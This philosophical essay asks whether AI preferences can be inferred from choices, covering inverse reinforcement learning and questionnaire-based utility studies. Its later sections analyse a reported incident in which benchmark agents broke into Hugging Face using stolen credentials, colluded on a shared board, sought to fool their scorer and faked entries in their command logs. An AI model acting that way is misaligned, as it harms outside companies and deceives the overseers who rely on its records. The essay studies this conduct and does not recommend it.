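Some researchers had already tried to model particular mistakes. In 2015 and 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the near future. Psychologists often describe this bias by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay in days. Suppose eating a cake is worth 6 to the cook on the day she eats it, and feeling well the next morning is worth 10. Ten days ahead, the cake is worth 6/11, or about 0.55, and feeling well is worth 10/12, or about 0.83, so she plans to skip the cake. When the evening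 comes, the cake is worth 6 and feeling well only 10/2 = 5, so she eats it.

If she does this nine times out of ten, an algorithm that treats mistakes as random noise will infer that she strongly prefers the cake. An algorithm like the one Evans and colleagues designed can instead infer that she would rather feel well and gives in to temptation, which is probably how most of us would describe her. But it has to assume that her plans show what she wants and her behaviour at the table does not. She might be too strict when she plans and judge better when the cake is in front of her.

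Another approach is to learn from data how people make mistakes. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. To learn the planner separately, an algorithm needs either examples where the person's wants are already known or an assumption about how she plans. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that an algorithm with a wrong model of human choice can make large errors about rewards, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

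The model of how people choose may have to be very accurate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that slight mistakes about how people choose can lead to very large mistakes about what they want. To see how this might happen, suppose the cook orders chicken at 99.9% of her restaurant dinners, fish at 0.09% and liver at 0.01%. If we assume that she chooses by the exponential rule with β = 1, fish must be better than liver by log 9, or about 2.2, which is more than twice the advantage that tea had over coffee. But she may order fish only when she misreads the menu, and actually prefer liver. The rule would then be wrong about fewer than one dinner in a thousand, but we would still conclude that she prefers fish to liver.

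Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of such mistakes, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that algorithms that assume perfectly optimal behaviour are worse still, because they tolerate essentially no departure from this assumption.

Recent work has concentrated on why people's choices look worse than they are. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider records that leave out something the person could see. A doctor might prescribe a strong drug because the patient looks grey and is sweating. If nobody recorded this, she will seem to have treated a mild case too aggressively, and an algorithm might conclude that she cares little about side effects. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the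 recorded observations that would make her decisions optimal.

Their method resembles charity because it assumes that the doctor had good reasons and then infers what she must have seen. It also has a similar weakness, since we can usually invent an observation that would have justified a real mistake. We can partly guard against this by considering the size of the change. We should be more suspicious of an account that needs many unrecorded symptoms than of one that needs a single grey face.

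Other researchers look for mistakes caused by limited attention or memory. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies simulated drivers who may not notice all the cones, parked cars and patches of ice in their way. In its comparison, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is given the drivers' desire to reach their goal without hitting anything, and can add a bonus for driving over ice. A large enough bonus might reproduce the route of a driver who hadn't noticed the ice, but the algorithm would then represent her as liking ice. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory. It assumes that both the person and the algorithm have an accurate model of the environment, and it expresses doubt that the memory model in its experiments is realistic enough for sophisticated agents.

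People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. When the cook tries a new restaurant, she may order three dishes she turns out to hate. Most algorithms assume that her policy doesn't change, so they would count these orders as evidence that she likes the dishes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and tries to infer the preferences of someone whose choices improve with experience.

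False beliefs are another source of apparent mistakes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that an agent's behaviour only partly determines its beliefs about how the world works, including what brings it reward. The paper therefore tries to establish the range of things the agent might do in new circumstances instead of settling on one account of the agent. This is a more modest aim than finding out what the agent wants, but it may often be enough for someone who needs to know whether the agent is safe.

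Each of these methods can improve on the assumption that people are rational apart from random noise, but they do so by specifying in advance what sort of mistake to look for. None removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes, since someone who forgets things or fails to notice ice could also have a planner that acts against her desires.

### Normative assumptions and charity

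Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and that these judgements often agree. Since their theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must already share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone.

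Lewis's constraints on interpretation are assumptions of this kind, and they would exclude all three odd accounts of the cook. If she is fully rational, she has a basic desire to pick up a hot pan, which is as hard to understand as a basic craving for mud. If she is fully anti-rational, her beliefs and desires never give her a good reason for what she does. If she is indifferent, she has no desires that could explain her actions. The theorem therefore supports Lewis's view that an interpreter needs more than fit with behaviour.

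The theorem gives less support to Davidson's claim that we must find other people's values largely correct. An algorithm could reject the odd accounts by assuming that people usually dislike being burnt and sometimes pick up pans without thinking. It would not have to assume that burns are bad or that there is any reason to avoid them.

Interpretationists might also object that Armstrong and Mindermann misdescribe the problem by writing as if the cook had a true reward function that the observer could miss even if he knew everything about her behaviour. If charity is part of what it is to have desires, the anti-rational account is ruled out, not just unlikely, because a state that always led her away from its object would not be a desire. This may well be right, but an engineer still has to turn charity into a program, and common sense does not determine how much weight to give each of its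 requirements.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's principle that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison does not quite fit desires, because it is a fact about the cook that she wants coffee, and a failure to infer that fact from her behaviour need not involve any gap between "is" and "ought". Hume's principle is more relevant when we have to decide which of a person's choices are mistakes. In a comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one reader describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and may really want to give it up. A machine could help by making it easier for him to drink less. But the same person has never tried heroin, and if he did, he would soon behave as if he wanted it, so a machine that treated his abstinence as the mistake would give him heroin.

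Most of us would say that his wish to drink less coffee tells us more about his values than the craving he would have for heroin. We say this partly because of what he thinks he has reason to do. A reward function, like the smoker's utilities, doesn't represent such a judgement separately. The algorithm can't count either his drinking or his wish to drink less as an error until somebody decides whether it should infer how strong his desires are or what he judges best.

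Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that it might help to look at how an agent reaches her decisions as well as what she does. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

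If Alice were a computer program, we could infer her values by reading her code. If the code estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when those chances were good, she would be trying to win money. If it estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were poor, she would be trying to lose it. But this works only if a variable named something like "Alice's cards" stands for her cards. Programmers choose names that other people can understand, but nobody has labelled the states of a human brain, so an observer who looked inside Alice's head would first have to find out what those states meant.

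## Do the choices and statements of language models reveal values?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody has labelled its internal states, but anyone can ask it what it prefers or what it thinks is wrong. An interpreter has to decide whether its answers are evidence of desires and normative beliefs, or only of what people tend to write.

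### Why conversation is not enough

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson thinks this prediction was probably right, but denies that the test can show whether a computer thinks.

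Suppose the interrogator faces a single object that answers in perfect English. Its answers fit together and seem to show knowledge of the world, so somebody's thought must lie behind them, but it may be the programmer's. A programmer could have linked the word "dog" to "barks" and "tail" without giving the object any way to link it to dogs. The radical interpreter worked out that "Pelu" was about rain by observing what prompted the word, but the interrogator cannot see the things in the world that prompt the object's words. Davidson objects that Turing's test hides too much of what an outsider could observe.

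He would therefore bring the object into the open and watch it deal with things that the interrogator can also see. Even this might not be enough, because he thinks meaning depends on history. Someone who learned the word "dog" from creatures that only look like dogs does not mean dog by it, even if they now apply it to dogs. Neither does a computer that has never had anything to do with dogs.

In *Representation and Interpretation*, also from 1990, Davidson applies his holism to computers. A chess computer doesn't want to win, because wanting to win requires some idea of what winning is in general, and other desires that might compete with it. A computer that displays when a flight leaves Turin on Tuesdays doesn't know when the flight leaves if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day.

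This last objection is much weaker against today's language models, which can explain flights, Turin and Tuesdays at length. The objection about history is harder to answer. A model that only converses is connected to dogs through people who saw dogs and wrote about them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses Steffen Koch's view that chains of communication link the names a model uses to whatever those writers had in mind. The paper denies that a model belongs to such chains, but holds that the model's sentences can still be true or false.

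Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that produces "I would prefer the horse" has not told us anything. But we would already need to know a good deal about which attitudes a model can have before accepting that it cannot have the intentions that meaning requires.

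An interpreter can observe more when a model acts. Companies now run models as agents, which issue commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. In July 2026 a large group of agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR sent investigators to find out why, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the vocabulary that the agents had developed. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some project. They learned that it was an agent's name once they had fuller records and could trace nearly every message to its sender. They also worked out that a "poisoned" agent was one that had seen an answer it was not supposed to have.

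This is close to what Davidson wanted the interrogator to be able to do. But these agents deal with files, passwords and servers, so on his view we have better grounds for saying what they mean by "password" than what they mean by "dog". We should also expect to have better grounds for attributing desires about files and scores than desires about world poverty, which researchers have mostly asked models about.

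### Asking a model to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

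Because a model's answers vary, they represent the utility of each outcome by a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 2 and a kayak has a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the horse with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The researchers find the means and variances that best fit the answers, and check how well these predict the model's preferences.

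Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences like Maurice's, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce them a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when nobody told them the probabilities. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was roughly the average for the individual candidates, as Jeffrey's decision theory requires.

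Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which each of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models' rankings better fitted the idea that they valued a starting point for where it would probably lead. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. We would expect these results if models valued hard work as a means to promotion, but a model that had merely picked up approval of hard work from people's writing might rank the starting points the same way.

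The most striking results concern human lives. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

A single exchange rate can mislead when the utility curves have different slopes. Suppose the utility of N American lives is ln(N) and the utility of N Japanese lives is ½·ln(N) + ln(10). One Japanese life is then worth ten American lives, but a hundred Japanese lives are worth a hundred American ones. Going from ten American lives to a hundred also adds no more utility than going from one to ten. It would be odd to value lives this way, though the curves may reflect a natural reaction to numbers.

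### Does the wording matter?

When a model has no firm preference, its choice often depends on the order of the options. GPT-4o then tends to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time when we average over both orders. This averaging also makes the fitted utilities better at predicting the model's other choices.

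This charitable interpretation may well be right. A cook who has to take either the knife or the dinner may take whichever is nearer. But a model with no attitude to kayaks or horses could also answer "A" every time, and we cannot tell from the better fit which kind of model we have.

They also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced spelling mistakes, changed the labels of the options, and placed the questions inside long records of software engineering. The utilities they inferred for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little, so the results did not depend on one lucky phrasing. The test is less informative about close comparisons, because two sets of utilities can correlate strongly just by ranking obvious cases the same way, such as falling poverty above an asteroid strike.

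Telling a model who it is makes a much bigger difference. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. If one model can express such different preferences on request, a well-ordered set of answers does not show that the preferences are the model's own. The answers it gives when nobody assigns it a role may not show its own preferences either, because companies train models to answer as a helpful assistant, which may also be a role.

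Training can also change a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities, though a sceptic could describe it as teaching the model to answer a questionnaire.

### Saying and choosing

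The sceptic's description is hard to refute because nearly all of the evidence consists of answers to questions, and a model that answers that it would choose the horse does not receive one. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly study stated preferences, not revealed ones.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far better than chance with so many paintings to choose from. But these answers are statements about hypothetical choices rather than actual choices, and the utilities failed to predict a substantial minority of them.

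According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, though its comparisons imply that it does. They take the comparisons to reveal values that the denial hides. This would often be reasonable with a person, whose actions can contradict her words. If a doctor says that all patients matter equally but always sees the rich ones first, we have reason to doubt her. But GPT-4o's denial and its comparisons are both answers to questions, and it is not obvious why the one-letter answers it gives in the comparisons should count for more. It would be better evidence if an agent in charge of a real medical budget kept sending the money to one country.

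Another experiment suggests that some of the answers describe people rather than the model. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, the kind that describes human impatience and explained why the cook ate the cake. The researchers conclude that such models place considerable weight on the future. But GPT-4o has no use for $1,000 and does not get tired of waiting, so a simpler explanation is that it answers as people would.

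### Looking inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

So these models seem to represent something that matches their choices. But what they represent might be how good people would think an outcome is. A shop assistant can know how much her customers would like each scarf without wanting any herself, and a probe of her brain might find that ranking too. Davidson similarly says that a system can contain a representation of an end without having that end.

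Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into a question about internal representations and a question about dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several leading philosophical theories of representation. Even if they are right, the shop assistant example shows why dispositions matter too. A representation of an outcome is part of a desire only if it helps cause behaviour that the agent expects to bring the outcome about. We could test for this by altering the internal state and seeing whether the model acts differently when working on a task. If only its answers to questionnaires changed, we would have little reason to call the state a desire.

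### Libraries that name themselves

A library contains many sentences about right and wrong but has no moral beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that language models likewise transmit what people have written without creating new content. Models produce sentences nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these may inherit their meaning from human text. If so, a model's sentence "It is wrong to deceive people" could be meaningful and true without expressing anything the model believes.

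They think this view has more trouble with new names for new things. One example comes from the agents at OpenAI, which the company had meant to keep apart. One of them found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and another agent asked it for its notes by that name. No human writer had used "PHASEONE10841" for that agent, so the name's reference is hard to trace to human text.

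An interpretationist can easily explain the name by saying that the agent wanted help and believed that others could reply more easily if it had one. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe their hearer may know the answer. It is hard to say what a chatbot wants when it lists the capitals of Europe. But PHASEONE10841 asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible, and it later passed on its findings to an agent that had more of its budget left. We can predict much of this behavior by assuming that it wanted to complete the task.

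Dennett would count that as a reason to credit the agent with desires. Someone who shares Peacocke's doubts about the body controlled from Mars will want to know more about how the agent produces its behaviour. But the case for interpretation is stronger here than it is for answers to a questionnaire, because the agent's words and actions explain each other. The desires also seem to belong to the individual agent, not to the model. Many of these agents were copies of one model, yet they had different tasks, gave each other orders and sometimes interfered with each other.

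### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. According to the ExploitGym paper, an estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

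Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so a desire to steal the answers does not seem to explain their behavior. They did not just submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags alone.

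An interpreter who assumed that they knew this would be baffled that they broke into another company when they had what they needed to pass. The interpreter might conclude that they did not care about passing, or that they enjoyed breaking in. But if we attribute a reasonable false belief to them, as Grandy did to Paul at the party, we can explain what they did by an ordinary desire to pass.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected Hugging Face to hold records of other attempts at the benchmark. One leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's servers might supply the programs the agents had to attack, which would let them substitute easier ones. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, the leading agent seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if it cared about the scorer and not about Hugging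 Face. But its record ends soon afterwards, and METR acknowledges that it may have run out of budget.

The scorer does not fully explain why so many agents joined in. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, over 90% took part. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after their own runs had ended, when doing so could no longer benefit them. One of these agents described this in its reasoning as altruistic.

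However, the agents may have given up little by helping in this way. Those that recruited volunteers for risky experiments looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and told at least one that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned. The agent that first suggested the scripts deleted its own script just before it finished. It had estimated that a more ambitious version had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task. At least in this agent, the desire to pass was stronger than the desire to help or find things out.

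The agents may also have thought they were following instructions. They received assignments from one another, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that their training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases. One agent noted, in METR's paraphrase, that the board was not prohibiting it from using some stolen credentials, as if the board had the authority to forbid this.

Helping and obeying would have led to much the same behaviour during the attack. We could distinguish them by putting copies of the model in the same situation and having the board order them to do something that would plainly harm the other agents' efforts. METR could not do this, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the attackers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able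 to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

### How far to trust the evidence

METR's account relies heavily on the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. We usually trust people's actions more than their words, but the record of these agents' actions was in some ways less reliable than their written reasoning, because about 7% of them had faked some entries to show a different command from the one they ran. They showed no interest in faking their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read it.

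So the written reasoning was probably not designed to mislead, but it still might not give the causes of what the agents did. Similarly, the cook who added sage thinking it was parsley had a good reason to add sage, but that reason did not cause her to add it.

There was also far too much reasoning for people to read, so METR analysed it with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers were also running. These assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the assistant did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR worries that its assistants may have presented "an overly charitable picture of agents' reasoning and deceptive behaviors". An interpreter who shares an agent's values can find its conduct reasonable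 for the wrong reasons, as could happen if the cook and the interpreter had both grown up enjoying public executions.

The faked entries raise a problem for anyone who tests models to learn their values. The agents knew they were taking a test and had a theory of how it worked. At least a fifth of them showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to trick the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. If an agent behaves well when it thinks somebody will check, it may want to behave well, or it may want a good score. To find out which, we have to see what it does when it thinks nobody is checking.

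Questionnaires have the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, ask models whether they would prefer to save a child from terminal illness or save OpenAI's models from deletion. Because hardly anyone but a researcher would ask this, a model could easily recognise the question as a test, even in the middle of a software record, and give the answer it predicts a good assistant would give.

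### What the agents thought was wrong

According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined in anyway. They may have been weak-willed, like the smoker, or they may have thought that helping their peers mattered more. They may also have used the word "unethical" because people describe such attacks that way, without it having any connection to what they were inclined to do.

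An interpreter looking for a stranger's word for "ought" would ask which of her words guide her decisions and her blame. Some of the agents' words fit this description fairly well. When one of them posted "HOLD", others were supposed to leave a shared file or server alone. One agent noticed that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep respecting it. When somebody ignored a different hold, the agent that had issued it complained, in METR's paraphrase, that someone "reckless or malign" had interfered. Another agent found that a file had disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not answering. It wondered whether breaking the rule that only one agent could write the file was worse than leaving it missing. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown so that the others could object, and then replaced the file. The agent responsible later thanked it.

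The agents did not always respect these rules. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. The rules may also have been only a convenience, like a queue, which people can respect without thinking it wrong to push in. But an interpreter who judged what words meant by their role in the agents' decisions would have more reason to translate "HOLD" as "you ought not to touch this" than to assume that "unethical" meant what we mean by it.
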